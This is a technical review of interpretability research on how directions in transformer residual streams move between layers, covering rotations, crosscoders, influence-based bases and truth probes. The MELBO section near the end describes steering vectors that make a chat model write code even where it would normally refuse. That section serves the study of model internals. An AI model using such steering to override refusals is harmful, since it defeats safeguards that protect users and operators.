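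Principal angles measure how far apart two subspaces are. To carry directions from one layer to the other, researchers can use orthogonal Procrustes, the best-rotation method that Ding and colleagues compared with CKA. With the same tokens in the rows of X and Y, the squared distance it minimises expands to

‖Y − XQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(QᵀXᵀY)

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on Q. If XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, that trace equals σ₁z₁₁ + σ₂z₂₂ + …, where Z = VᵀQᵀU. Z is orthogonal, so no entry exceeds 1, and the sum is largest when Z is the identity. This gives Q = UVᵀ. In the 90-degree example, Qᵀ correctly takes (1, 0) to (0, 1).

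High-variance directions affect the fit most, and the fit is arbitrary in directions where the tokens don't vary. Fitting therefore requires many tokens, and a separate set for testing.

### Drift and translators in Pythia 12B

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, measured how the layers of Pythia 12B differ. They computed the covariance matrix of the activations at each layer and took the cosine between each pair of matrices, treating each matrix as one long vector. If the layers have principal directions vᵢ and wⱼ with variances λᵢ and μⱼ, this cosine is

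Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (vᵢ·wⱼ)² / (√Σᵢ λᵢ² × √Σⱼ μⱼ²)

The formula for CKA has the same form, but uses correlations between scores instead of the dot products vᵢ·wⱼ. The covariance comparison uses the dot products, so it measures the angles between directions, weighted by variance.

Layer 4 introduced two outlier dimensions with such large variance that they dominated the comparison. Dimensions like these can make the similarity between layers badly misleading, either too low or too high. If an early layer has 100 directions with variance 1, and a later layer has the same 100 plus one with variance 1,000, their similarity is only 0.01, even though the later layer keeps everything in the early one. If two layers share the direction with variance 1,000, but the other 100 directions in one layer are all at right angles to the other 100 in the other layer, their similarity is 0.9999.

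With the two outlier dimensions removed, the difference between two layers' covariances grew smoothly with the number of layers between them. There was often a sharp change at the last layer. This is a problem for the logit lens, which applies the final normalisation and unembedding directly to a middle layer's activations.

Belrose and colleagues therefore added a translator to each layer. It replaces h with Ah + b before the unembedding, where A is a matrix and b a vector. They trained A and b to bring the resulting predictions as close as possible to the model's final ones. This "tuned lens" predicted the next token much better than the logit lens. But because A can be any matrix, the tuned lens's success doesn't show whether the layers differ by a rotation or by uneven stretching.

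They also applied each translator to layers it wasn't trained on and recorded the increase in loss, which they call the transfer penalty. The penalty was low between nearby layers. Across pairs of layers, the rank correlation between penalty and covariance similarity was −0.78. A translator trained on a layer with the outlier dimensions did worse on a layer without them than the other way round.

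The correlation of −0.78 needs some caution, because the distance between layers probably affects both quantities. Layers far apart have less similar covariances and higher penalties, so the two would correlate even if covariance had nothing to do with transfer. Comparing only pairs of layers the same distance apart would remove this effect.

### Similarity that comes from addition

Neighbouring layers of a transformer look alike for a simple reason. Each layer only adds to the vector it receives, so most of that vector is still there afterwards. Suppose a layer writes a vector perpendicular to h and 30% as long. The cosine between h and h + F(h) is then

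1 / √(1 + 0.3²) = 0.96

even if the write is random noise. If every layer does this, always at right angles to everything already in the stream, the cosine with the starting vector is still 0.65 after ten layers and 0.42 after twenty. So random writes alone would make neighbours look similar and produce a smooth decline with distance.

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) found that adjacent layers were more similar in larger Pythia models. They first subtracted each layer's mean, so the similarity isn't due to a shared mean. The result fits their expectation that each layer of a larger model changes the residual stream less, but it is only weak evidence about whether individual features keep their directions.

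One control is to shuffle a layer's writes among the tokens before adding them back. This preserves the size and direction of the writes but breaks their connection to what the layer read. Only similarity above the shuffled level is evidence that the layer treats related tokens in related ways. One can also leave out h and compare only what the layers add. For a method that predicts where a direction goes next, the obvious baseline is to predict that the direction stays the same.

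### Comparing what the layers do

Li and Papyan (2024), in *Residual Alignment*, took this last approach with image classifiers. For each block of a ResNet, they computed the Jacobian J of F at a given input. J describes how a small change in the block's input changes what the block adds to h, and it excludes the skip connection that carries h forward. They took the SVD of each Jacobian, Jᵢ = UᵢSᵢVᵢᵀ, and calculated UⱼᵀJᵢVⱼ using up to 30 leading singular vectors of block j. This matrix is diagonal if blocks i and j share those vectors.

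The matrix was close to diagonal for almost every pair of blocks. The left and right singular vectors also aligned with each other, so the blocks read and wrote along much the same directions. The alignment was absent before training and in eight-block networks without skip connections. In fully connected networks, the number of aligned dimensions was at most the number of classes.

Li and Papyan describe this as a property of models that generalise well, but their fully connected ResNet reached only 58.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 88.5% for a convolutional one. They also used strong weight decay, which they found increases the alignment, so networks trained with a more usual amount may show less of it.

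Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, extended the test to more than 30 language models. The leading singular vectors of one block nearly diagonalised the Jacobians of the other blocks in trained models, but not in untrained ones. This alignment, called coupling, rose throughout training in Pythia 6.9B and 12B and became strongest between neighbouring layers. The Jacobians exclude the skip connection, so the addition of each block's input to its output can't by itself explain the coupling.

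To summarise each pair of blocks in one number, Aubry and colleagues compare A = U′ᵀJV′ with the matrix S of J's own K largest singular values:

coupling = 1 − ‖A − S‖ / (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K)

The coupling is 1 when the directions agree perfectly, but it does not fall to 0 when they are unrelated. In that case A is close to zero, and the coupling is about 1 − ‖S‖/(s₁ + … + s_K). This is 0.68 for ten equal singular values and 0.96 for 512, a tenth of Pythia 12B's width. Real singular values are unequal, which lowers this baseline, but it varies from model to model.

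This matters for the main result, a correlation between coupling and benchmark scores across models with an R² of 0.8. That calculation sets K to a tenth of each model's width. Coupling predicted scores better than width, depth or parameter count did, so width alone doesn't explain the correlation, but flatter singular values in better models could partly explain it. For small vision transformers, R² was 0.93, but the data points were checkpoints from the same training runs. Coupling and accuracy both rise during training, so a high correlation was likely anyway. The diagonal patterns and the comparison with untrained models are stronger evidence.

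### Do concept directions turn?

Shared singular vectors show that layers operate along common axes, but a concept's direction can still change from layer to layer. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) traces 17 concepts through 29 models, defining each concept's direction as the difference between the average activations of contrasting texts. It compares this direction at the start and end of the layers over which the concept takes shape. The cosine between the two directions was below 0.1 in 15.4% of the 493 concept-model pairs, so a probe taken from the start would have been almost useless at the end.

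Noise can also make two estimates of the same direction differ, so the paper splits the texts in half and estimates the direction separately on each half. In seven models, including Pythia-410M and Pythia-2.8B, the cosine between the two estimates was 0.966 to 0.975, so noise is unlikely to explain most of the change in direction across layers. But these cosines are from the layer where the concept peaks. At the start of the range, the concept is weaker and the estimate is probably less reliable, so noise could still explain some of the cosines near zero.

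If all the concepts turn together, a single rotation should map them from one layer to the next. Oskin tested this in *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) on 12-layer models the size of GPT-2 small. A rotation fitted only to the general stream of tokens, not to the concepts, mapped the concepts between layers with an R² of 0.93 in the earlier part of the network. Oskin compared the fit with a baseline of no motion, which is the right comparison for a residual stream.

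A rotation did much worse near the output, where the best one captured only 38% of the change over the last layers. 64% of the final state was new content that no rotation of the earlier state could produce. The activations also grew to 1.74 times their earlier length, while a rotation leaves length unchanged. To check the method, Oskin inserted a known rotation between two layers and recovered it with an R² of 1.00.

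Oskin attributes the turning to the antisymmetric part of each layer's Jacobian. Any Jacobian splits into two parts:

J = (J + Jᵀ)/2 + (J − Jᵀ)/2

The first part of J is symmetric and stretches the stream along fixed axes. The second part, K, adds a vector perpendicular to h, because h·Kh is always zero. A small step in that direction turns h but barely changes its length. If a block's left and right singular vectors agree, as Li and Papyan found in ResNets, J is nearly symmetric and should stretch far more than it turns. The two results can both hold, since Li and Papyan studied only the leading singular vectors of image networks. Computing both parts of J for the same Pythia checkpoint would show how much of the stream's movement each part explains.

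*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) uses another method to separate rotation from stretching. It fits an unrestricted linear map to each layer, then a rotation to the same activations, and calls the difference in accuracy the shear. On new data, the rotation predicted most of what the unrestricted map could. The shear was three to five times as large in the first layer as in any later layer, so a rotation is a poor way to follow directions from the embeddings into the first few layers.

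### Matching one dictionary to another

Rotations describe how the whole stream moves. One way to follow individual features is to train a sparse autoencoder on each layer and match their dictionaries. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) did this in *Mechanistic Permutability* for Gemma-2-2B, with about 16,000 features per layer. They looked for the one-to-one pairing that minimises the total squared distance between the features' weights, so the matching step requires no text.

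Because activations grow with depth, the same feature may have a similar direction but a different scale in two layers. Each autoencoder feature becomes active only above a threshold, and these thresholds grow along with the activations. Balagansky and colleagues multiply each feature's write direction by its threshold and divide its read direction by the same number. This improved the matching without changing the autoencoder's output.

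GPT-4o mini then compared written descriptions of the matched features. Almost none had the same meaning in the early layers, but the share rose after layer 10. Starting from layers 10, 12 and 20, similarity declined gradually and remained substantial for about five layers.

The choice of autoencoders may partly explain the early failures. The layer 2 autoencoder had 141 active features per token on average and the layer 3 autoencoder had 59, which means that many features active at layer 2 could not have had an active partner at layer 3. Matching improved when Balagansky and colleagues chose autoencoders with similar numbers of active features.

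They also skipped a layer and used the matching to predict its output. They encoded the activations before the layer, paired each feature with its match and decoded the result with the next layer's dictionary. In later layers, this worked about as well as decoding with the original dictionary, which assumes the layer changes nothing. In early layers, it worked worse.

### One dictionary for every layer

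Lawson and colleagues instead trained a single sparse autoencoder on all the layers of a Pythia model, treating each layer's activation as a separate example. Each dictionary entry therefore has the same direction at every layer, so it can follow a feature only if the feature's direction doesn't change. They expected an entry to become active at some layer and stay active in later ones.

Most entries were active at just one layer for a given token, but that layer could differ between tokens. Lawson and colleagues measured this with the variance of the layer number at which an entry is active. Across tokens, the average variance for one entry was 54–88% of the variance for all entries together. An entry's variance on a single token was only about 1–10% of its variance across tokens.

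The autoencoder's design may exaggerate the switching. Only the 32 strongest entries can be active at once, and the dictionary has 64 times as many entries as the stream has dimensions, so a small change in angle could replace one entry with a near-duplicate even if the information is the same. The reconstruction also loses some information the model uses, since substituting it for a layer's activations raised the prediction loss by 0.40 to 0.57 in the five Pythia models.

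If the layers differed only in their coordinates, passing the activations through Belrose and colleagues' translators first should have helped entries persist. For a single token, entries were then active over somewhat more layers, but across tokens the share fell to 37–41%, so the translators did not clearly help.

A crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, removes the requirement of a fixed angle. It computes one set of scores z from all the layers and gives each entry a separate direction in each layer:

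z = TopK(ReLU(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + … + c))

x̂ₗ = Dₗz + bₗ

Here xₗ is the activation at layer l, Eₗ and Dₗ are that layer's encoder and decoder, and TopK keeps only the largest scores, though the exact sparsity rule varies. In the 90-degree example, one entry could have the direction (1, 0) before the layer and (0, 1) after it. These now count as the same feature because they share one score, whatever the angle between them.

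However, that score can depend on later layers. Barez and colleagues distinguish causal crosscoders, which read only from the current layer and earlier ones, from acausal crosscoders, which read from any layer. An acausal crosscoder may describe a feature at layer 5 using information the model doesn't compute until layer 20, so it doesn't reliably show how the model works step by step.

Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (*fmxcoders*, 2026) checked whether crosscoder entries span layers. They trained crosscoders on eight middle layers of several models, including Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. The usual check uses the length of an entry's direction in each layer. They added up the eight lengths and divided by the largest, which gives 1 if the entry writes to only one layer and 8 if it writes equally to all of them. The average in Pythia-410M was above 7.

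They then zeroed one layer's activations at a time and recorded how much each entry's score changed. The same ratio, calculated from these changes, averaged only about 2. Entries wrote to nearly every layer but mostly read from one or two.

Some of this gap is expected, because neighbouring layers contain much of the same information and reading several of them may add little. A low ratio therefore doesn't prove that an entry's directions in the other layers are wrong. But standard crosscoders did poorly on other measures. Demou and colleagues tested how well single entries identify properties such as a text's topic, language or sentiment, using the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

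| Dictionary | Pythia-410M: squared error | F1 | Pythia-1.4B: squared error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate autoencoders | 0.03 | 65.0 | 0.22 | 64.6 |
| Standard crosscoder | 0.05 | 47.4 | 0.31 | 47.0 |
| Fmxcoder, no masking | 0.03 | 74.3 | 0.22 | 78.4 |
| Fmxcoder, 5% masking | 0.03 | 68.1 | 0.23 | 71.2 |

The fmxcoder builds every entry's weights from a smaller set of patterns shared by all the layers. With masking, training also hides each layer's activations 5% of the time, which penalises entries that rely on a single layer. Together, the two changes roughly doubled the reading ratio in Pythia-410M. GPT-4o mini classified 1,324 of the fmxcoder's 16,384 entries as representing a meaning, compared with 128 in the standard crosscoder.

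The best F1 scores came from the version without masking, whose reading ratio in Pythia-410M was still about 2. The improvement in finding text properties therefore came from sharing weights, not from reading more layers. Each result comes from a single training run.

### Predicting the next layer's features

Some newer dictionaries model how a layer changes features instead of only describing several layers jointly. A cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and predicts the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. *Circuit Tracing* replaces the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with one so that researchers can follow a computation from feature to feature. Middle layers are harder to reconstruct, and *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports better overall reconstruction when training can give these layers a larger share of the active features.

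Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, train each layer's features to predict the next layer's features, starting at the output and working backwards. An encoder turns the activation at layer t into 32 active features, and a decoder uses them to predict the activation at layer t + 1. The encoder for layer t + 1, already trained and now fixed, converts that prediction into features. Training brings these features close to the ones the same encoder finds in the real activation at layer t + 1.

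The connection between feature i in one layer and feature j in the next is entry (j, i) of

M = E_next D

This is the dot product of what feature i writes and what feature j reads, the same quantity that linked attention heads in GPT-2. Across eight models, including three Pythias, each feature's connections were concentrated on fewer features in the next layer than with comparable methods. Kaneko and colleagues warn that they trained for something close to this concentration. They treat steering and ablation as the main independent evidence because training did not directly optimise either.

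### When a rotation is enough

Dictionaries are a better choice than rotations when features appear, disappear or combine between layers, because a rotation can't create a feature or merge two. Rotations also do badly in the first layer and near the output, where the residual stream changes shape or gains new content. Aligning layers with a rotation can then attribute the change to the wrong cause. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) rotates each layer's activations towards a target layer and treats the remaining differences as steps of reasoning, but this would also count any uneven stretching between layers as reasoning.

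Matching directions across the middle layers of a network takes much less computation with a rotation than with a crosscoder. A rotation between two layers of Pythia-410M is a matrix with about a million entries, and it can be computed with a single SVD. A standard crosscoder with 16,384 dictionary entries over eight layers of the same model has about 268 million weights to train.

A rotation also works when the features aren't perpendicular. PCA forces right angles between directions, but Procrustes preserves the existing angles, so it can map a whole dictionary of overlapping features from one space to another. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) did this between nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70M. A sparse autoencoder from one copy failed on another, with negative variance explained. One rotation per pair of models raised the variance explained to between 0.85 and 0.99.

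The individual features matched less well. Agreement in when they were active rose from 0.01–0.07 to only 0.25–0.44, so reconstruction can be good even when many features are mismatched. Steering results were more encouraging. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), vectors moved between models by a rotation had 81–92% of the steering effect of those moved by the best linear map, although in some cases both had a much weaker effect than the receiving model's own vector.

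The same transfer would work between two layers of one Pythia model. A researcher could train a dictionary at layer 5, rotate it to layer 20, and compare its reconstructions, active features and steering effects with those of the unrotated dictionary.

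## Choosing the next direction: variance, influence and known concepts

Rotating a set of directions into another layer preserves whatever choices produced the set. When a method picks perpendicular directions one at a time, each choice also limits the next. Most such methods repeat the same loop. They find the unit vector v that does best on some criterion, subtract its contribution from every activation, and search the remaining subspace for the next vector. With centred activations X, the subtraction is

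X′ = X − Xvvᵀ

In PCA, the criterion is variance. If λ is the variance along v, the subtraction changes the covariance matrix from C to C − λvvᵀ. In the first worked example, removing (1, 1)/√2, which has variance 8, gives

```
| 5  3 |  −  | 4  4 |  =  |  1  −1 |
| 3  5 |     | 4  4 |     | −1   1 |
```

The leading eigenvector of the result is (1, −1)/√2 with variance 2, the same second direction as before.

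PCA picks the best remaining direction at each step, and the first k directions it picks are also the best set of k. This holds for any criterion of the form vᵀMv, where M is a fixed symmetric matrix. It isn't guaranteed for other criteria, where an early choice can rule out better ones later. In a full orthogonal basis, the last direction must be perpendicular to all the others, so they determine it up to sign, whatever the criterion.

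### What removal does to an overlapping feature

Suppose a researcher already knows two concepts and wants a direction for each. The first is u = (1, 0) and the other is f = (0.8, 0.6), about 37 degrees away. Removing u from f leaves

f − (u·f)u = (0, 0.6)

The feature now has length 0.6 and has lost 64% of its squared length. The search can only return (0, 1), which is 53 degrees from f.

If an activation is h = au + bf, its score on (0, 1) is 0.6b. This score doesn't depend on a, but it is smaller than b, so the same amount of noise causes a larger relative error. The direction is worse for steering, because (0, 1) = (5/3)f − (4/3)u, so pushing along it to strengthen the second concept also weakens the first.

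Removing f first gives a different pair, f and (0.6, −0.8), so the order determines which concept keeps its own direction. With many concepts, the last ones can lose most of their length. For example, a feature with a cosine of 0.3 to each of ten mutually perpendicular directions keeps only a tenth of its squared length after all ten are removed.

### Searching by influence

Belrose and colleagues kept the loop but replaced variance with influence, a measure of how much the output depends on a direction. Their method, causal basis extraction, applies to any function f that turns an activation into a prediction. For f, they used the tuned lens, which decodes a prediction from a middle layer using that layer's translator.

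The method erases a direction by mean ablation, which sets every activation's score on v to the average score. If μ is the mean activation, the erased version of h is

r(h, v) = h − (v·(h − μ))v

The influence of v is the average difference between the predictions before and after erasure, measured by the KL divergence:

influence(v) = average over h of KL(f(h) ‖ f(r(h, v)))

Each search looks for the unit vector with the most influence that is perpendicular to all the vectors already found. No formula gives this vector, so Belrose and colleagues use L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the function's curvature from successive gradients. They measure influence on a single batch of 131,072 tokens. The search converged faster when it started from the singular vectors of the lens instead of random directions.

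A perfect optimiser would find a less influential direction each time, because each search covers a smaller space than the one before. In practice, influence sometimes rose, which means that an earlier search had missed a better direction. Belrose and colleagues sort the directions by influence at the end, but the directions themselves still depend on the order in which the searches found them.

They then erased the same directions from the model's own activations. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model was 0.89. Every direction that mattered to the lens also mattered to the model. The model was more sensitive than the lens overall, and erasing any direction changed the model's predictions by at least 0.002 bits.

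Some correlation would probably appear for almost any set of directions, since erasing a high-variance direction disturbs both the lens and the model more than erasing a low-variance one. Repeating the test with principal directions would show how much the search adds.

In Pythia 160M, Belrose and colleagues also tested whether changing an activation shifts the lens's and the model's token probabilities in the same way. They replaced the activation's component in the top ten directions with the corresponding component from another text. The shifts agreed more in later layers, and more for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

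The method needs a lot of compute because a full basis takes one search per residual stream dimension, or 1,024 per layer in Pythia 410M. The searches must also run one after another. Belrose and colleagues suggest searching for a whole subspace at each step instead.

### Influence combines variance and sensitivity

In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026), a formula for small pushes helps explain what an influence search prefers. Adding αv to an activation h changes the model's predictions by approximately

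KL ≈ (α²/2) vᵀGv, where G = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

Here p is the list of token probabilities and J contains the derivatives of the token scores with respect to h. The quantity vᵀGv is the output's sensitivity to v. Shafran and Geva tried 64 random directions at 14 strengths in each of four language models, and the predicted changes closely matched the observed ones.

Mean ablation is a push of size v·(h − μ) against v. If sensitivity is unrelated to the size of the score, averaging over activations gives

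influence(v) ≈ ½ × variance along v × average sensitivity to v

This is a product of two quadratic forms, so PCA's guarantee doesn't apply. For example, suppose two uncorrelated neurons have mean zero and variances of 9 and 1. The output's sensitivities to them are 4 and 7 in case A, and 1 and 8 in case B.

| Direction | Variance | Sensitivity, A | Influence, A | Sensitivity, B | Influence, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
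| (1, 0) | 9 | 4 | 18 | 1 | 4.5 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 7 | 3.5 | 8 | 4 |
| (1, 1)/√2 | 5 | 5.5 | 13.75 | 4.5 | 11.25 |
| (1, −1)/√2 | 5 | 5.5 | 13.75 | 4.5 | 11.25 |

In case A, the search takes neuron 1 first, which leaves only neuron 2. Their influences add up to 21.5, while the two diagonals would have reached 27.5, so the best first choice leads to a worse pair.

In case B, the most influential direction is almost exactly a diagonal, even though the neurons are independent and affect the output separately. Erasing (1, 1)/√2 from the activation (3, 0) gives (1.5, −1.5). This moves neuron 2 from 0 to −1.5, which has a large effect on the output. High influence therefore doesn't prove that the model uses the direction, because the erasure itself copies some of neuron 1's variation into neuron 2, to which the output is most sensitive.

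Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, describe a related problem. Besides deleting information, ablation can do damage by inserting misleading information, which they call spoofing. They replace a component with the constant that does the least damage instead of with its mean. In GPT-2 small, on the indirect object identification task, this did 33% as much damage as mean ablation for the median attention head or MLP block. Their method would not help in case B, where the mean is already the best constant.

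Li and Janson improve the causal basis by replacing its iterative search, which they call "expensive and unstable", with one SVD. Let W be the matrix of the tuned lens and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. An activation can then be written as h = μ + Σ^(1/2)z, where μ is the mean activation and z has variance 1 in every direction. The lens output varies with WΣ^(1/2)z, so the SVD of WΣ^(1/2) ranks the directions of z by how far they move that output. Multiplying those directions by Σ^(1/2) maps them back to activation space.

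This criterion is quadratic, so the order of the choices no longer matters. If W in case B multiplies the neurons by 1 and √8, then WΣ^(1/2) has singular values of 3 and 2.83, and its singular vectors point along the neuron axes.

The directions are perpendicular only in the coordinates of z. For example, if two neurons have standard deviations of 2 and 1 and the singular vectors are the two diagonals, the final directions are (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are 53 degrees apart. The method also measures how far the lens's estimate of the final residual stream moves, so a large move would rank highly even if it had no effect on the predictions after unembedding.

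### Searching by effect on the next layer

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, choose directions by their effect on the next layer instead of on the final prediction. They start with PCA at the last layer and work backwards. At each earlier layer, the method has two steps:

1. Run PCA, drop directions with almost no variance, and rescale the rest to variance 1.
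2. Compute the Jacobian J(x), the derivatives of the next layer's features with respect to these rescaled scores, for every input x. Stack the Jacobians and take the SVD.

The right singular vectors are the eigenvectors of the average of J(x)ᵀJ(x), so this criterion is also quadratic. The method drops directions that don't affect the next layer and scales the others by how much they affect it. If the next layer were linear, the calculation would be much the same as Li and Janson's. Again, the directions are orthogonal only in the rescaled coordinates.

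The choice of features at one layer still constrains the choice at the layer before it, because the later features define what counts as an effect at the earlier layer.

Bushnaq and colleagues first tested the Local Interaction Basis on five small transformers trained to add two numbers modulo 113. They counted how many of the first 25 directions between the attention layer and the MLP received input from the previous layer but had no visible effect on the next. PCA produced 14 such directions across the five networks, and the Local Interaction Basis produced 3. This difference is partly due to the method's design, since it ranks directions by their effect on the next layer.

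The new method's directions were not clearly easier to interpret than PCA's. These networks add numbers by combining waves of different frequencies, so a clean feature should mostly contain one frequency. Among the top ten directions of every layer, 74 of the new method's directions and 68 of PCA's mostly contained one frequency, and the whole difference came from one network.

The results were better on small fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10. In each layer, the method put nearly all the information about whether an image showed an animal or a vehicle into one direction, while PCA spread it over several. The last layer's direction alone separated animals from vehicles almost as well as the network's output did, with an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.932 against 0.946. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance.

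The animal or vehicle label explained only 54% of the variance in the scores on this direction. To test whether the rest was noise, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced each image's score with the average for its true group. Accuracy on the ten classes rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. This supports their interpretation, because supplying part of the right answer should help if the network uses the direction to distinguish animals from vehicles.

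The method mostly failed on language models. In GPT-2 small, the first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, but PCA found much the same directions. Most of the other directions had no clear meaning. For one direction, the highest scores came from "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and from surnames beginning with H, but neither pattern explained the examples with mid-range scores.

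Bushnaq and colleagues also counted how many connections between directions they could remove while keeping the rise in loss below 0.1. They could remove 80–95% with either method, and the new one had a slight but inconsistent advantage. They suspect it is wrong to assume that language models have no more features than dimensions. If so, a better criterion for choosing perpendicular directions won't fix the problem.

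### Truth as a known concept

Another way to choose a direction is to use labels. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) takes its first direction from a linear probe trained to separate true statements from false ones. It then projects that direction out and uses PCA to find the direction with the most variance in the remaining subspace. The table gives each direction's share of the variance at layer 25 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

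| Statements | Truth direction | Largest perpendicular direction |
|---|---|---|
| One arithmetic operation ("37 + 15 = 52.") | 1.0% | 32.6% |
| City and country | 17.0% | 29.3% |
| Negated city and country | 13.6% | 8.5% |
| Two city facts joined by "and" | 29.3% | 18.5% |
| Counting the cities in one country from a list of five | 1.1% | 42.6% |
| Average over all nine tasks | 7.5% | 26.9% |

For simple arithmetic, correct and incorrect equations separate along a direction with only 1% of the variance, so someone who ran PCA and looked at the largest directions could easily miss it. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions would average 0.02%, so even here the truth direction has about 40 times as much variance.

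Variance is not always misleading, since in two of the tasks truth has more variance than the largest perpendicular direction. Whether it misleads depends on what else differs between the examples. The city statements share a template, so they vary less in ways unrelated to truth, whereas the equations contain many different numbers and operations.

A direction found using labels may also fail to represent the intended concept. Between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on plain city statements classified them almost perfectly but gave negated statements the opposite labels, because its direction was tied to the wording of the sentence. The probe worked on both kinds of statement only in the middle layers.

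A direction that identifies a concept may also have little effect on the output. Across 50 concepts, Shafran and Geva found that probe directions affected the output 38% more than random directions did, and directions from the difference between average activations affected it 90% more. The sensitivity was concentrated in a small part of the residual stream, equivalent to 23–47 directions in the median case, which changed with context. The same concept direction could promote its concept in one context and suppress it in another.

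Restricting probe training to the directions the output is sensitive to improved steering by 17–118%, depending on the model, and reduced concept detection by only 3%. Combining labels with influence therefore works better for steering than using labels alone. The result also suggests that one fixed ranking by average influence leaves out much of what matters in a particular context.

### Removing the prediction first

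Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, starts with the token the model is about to predict. The method splits each activation into four parts, removing them in this order:

| Part | How Guda finds it | Effective dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| P | Unembedding direction of the predicted token | 1 |
| D | Leading PCA directions of what remains across the prompts | about 4 |
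| S | Leading PCA directions of what remains after that | about 10 |
| F | Everything else | 33–65 |

The figures for D and S are averages, and the figures for F are a range. They come from ten instruction-tuned models, each given 14 questions with 16 wordings per question. F covers thousands of dimensions, but its variance is concentrated in far fewer.

D, S and F are perpendicular to one another, but P need not be perpendicular to D, although Guda describes all four parts as strictly orthogonal. P is a different direction for each predicted token, while D is the same for all prompts. Suppose one prompt has the activation (5, 2) and the prediction direction (1, 0), and another has (3, 6) and (0, 1). Removing the part along each prediction direction leaves (0, 2) and (3, 0). PCA on these remainders gives the direction (3, −2), which isn't perpendicular to either prediction direction. In the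 real models the overlap is probably small, because the prediction direction is nearly perpendicular to the main axes of variance.

Guda found the same overall structure in all 18 models tested, which had 7 to 120 billion parameters. The size of D didn't grow with the width of the residual stream, but it depended on the prompts. On open-ended story openings, D averaged 13.6 dimensions instead of about 4.

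Guda tested whether starting with the prediction matters by comparing the method with a split based only on variance. For each example, Guda divided the distance to its eighth-nearest neighbour by the average distance between examples, so a low ratio indicates tight clusters. The ratio was lowest in D and highest in F. This is expected because F has more dimensions, and distances become more alike as the number of dimensions grows. The variance-based split reproduced 80% of this difference on the reworded questions but only 46% on a mixed set of languages, code and mathematics. Guda acknowledges that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the prediction first, because the two splits also group the dimensions differently.

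Surprisingly, wordings of the same question were further apart in angle in F than wordings of different questions. Guda suggests that F compensates for differences in the other parts. The order in which the parts were removed could also produce this pattern. If D and S contained all the differences between the questions' averages, the 16 remainders for each question, measured from the overall mean, would add up to zero. If the remainders also had equal lengths, pairs from the same question would have an average cosine of −1/15, while pairs from different questions would average zero. Applying the method to artificial data with 14 groups would show how much of the finding the order of removal explains.

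Guda also disrupted the parts while the models were running. Disrupting F once, in an early layer, changed the next-token predictions 50 to 1,000 times as much as disrupting D or S, but F is also vastly larger. Halving all of F had about the same effect as fully rotating the four or so dimensions of D. Later layers also reversed much of the change to D, returning it to within two degrees of its original direction in the seven models that were not mixtures of experts.

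Disrupting D throughout generation changed the text immediately and often changed the kind of task the model seemed to be doing. Disrupting S in the same way took effect several tokens later and usually left the task intact. D and S might have different functions, but D also has more variance by construction, so rotating it moves the activation further. Disrupting the next group of high-variance directions, taken from inside F, had effects similar to disrupting S. The boundary between S and F therefore seems to come from the method rather than from a division in the model.

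### Eight hundred directions with one function

Perpendicular directions can have the same effect on later layers. If those layers depend only on the sum h₁ + h₂, adding (1, 0) to the activations (h₁, h₂) has the same effect as adding (0, 1).

MELBO, a method by Mack and Turner, looks for vectors of fixed length that change later activations as much as possible when added at an earlier layer. It keeps each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones in order to find different behaviours. In Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small language model with a 2,048-dimensional residual stream, adding one of these vectors at layer 8 makes the model answer in Python, even when it would normally refuse the request.

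A modified search looks for perpendicular vectors that cause the same behaviour as the original. It uses gradient descent to find a vector that produces the same average activations at layer 16 as the original, and after every step it projects out all the vectors found so far. More than 800 vectors found this way make the model write code, mostly in Python. After that, code becomes rarer and refusals replace it.

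One possible explanation is that all these vectors contain a little of a single "code" direction c. Because the vectors are perpendicular, their squared cosines with c add up to at most 1. If 800 vectors share c equally, each has a cosine of at most 0.035 with it. The new vectors have lengths of about 20, compared with 7 for the original, so each pushes the activation at most 0.7 along c. But about one in 18 random vectors of length 20 would push at least that far, so if this explanation is right, random vectors should often make the model write code too.

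Averaging 20 vectors that have the same component along c preserves that component and makes the others much smaller. The average should therefore still produce code, but the model refuses. It produces code again when the average is scaled up to the length of the individual vectors. Length evidently matters as well as direction, which a single linear code direction doesn't explain.

The layers in between are nonlinear, so many different inputs can lead to nearly the same activations at layer 16. The new vectors may also be artificial inputs that the model never produces. They stop working when shortened to the original vector's length of 7, which fits this explanation, although they work on a range of prompts. Measuring the scores on these directions during normal code writing would show whether the model ever uses them.

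The truth probes are a less artificial example. Poulis and colleagues trained one set on plain statements and another on the same statements placed between the question "Is the following correct?" and the cue "Answer:". For simple facts, the two truth directions were almost perpendicular, although both separated true statements from false ones. When they used the question without the cue, the truth directions stayed closely aligned with those from plain statements.

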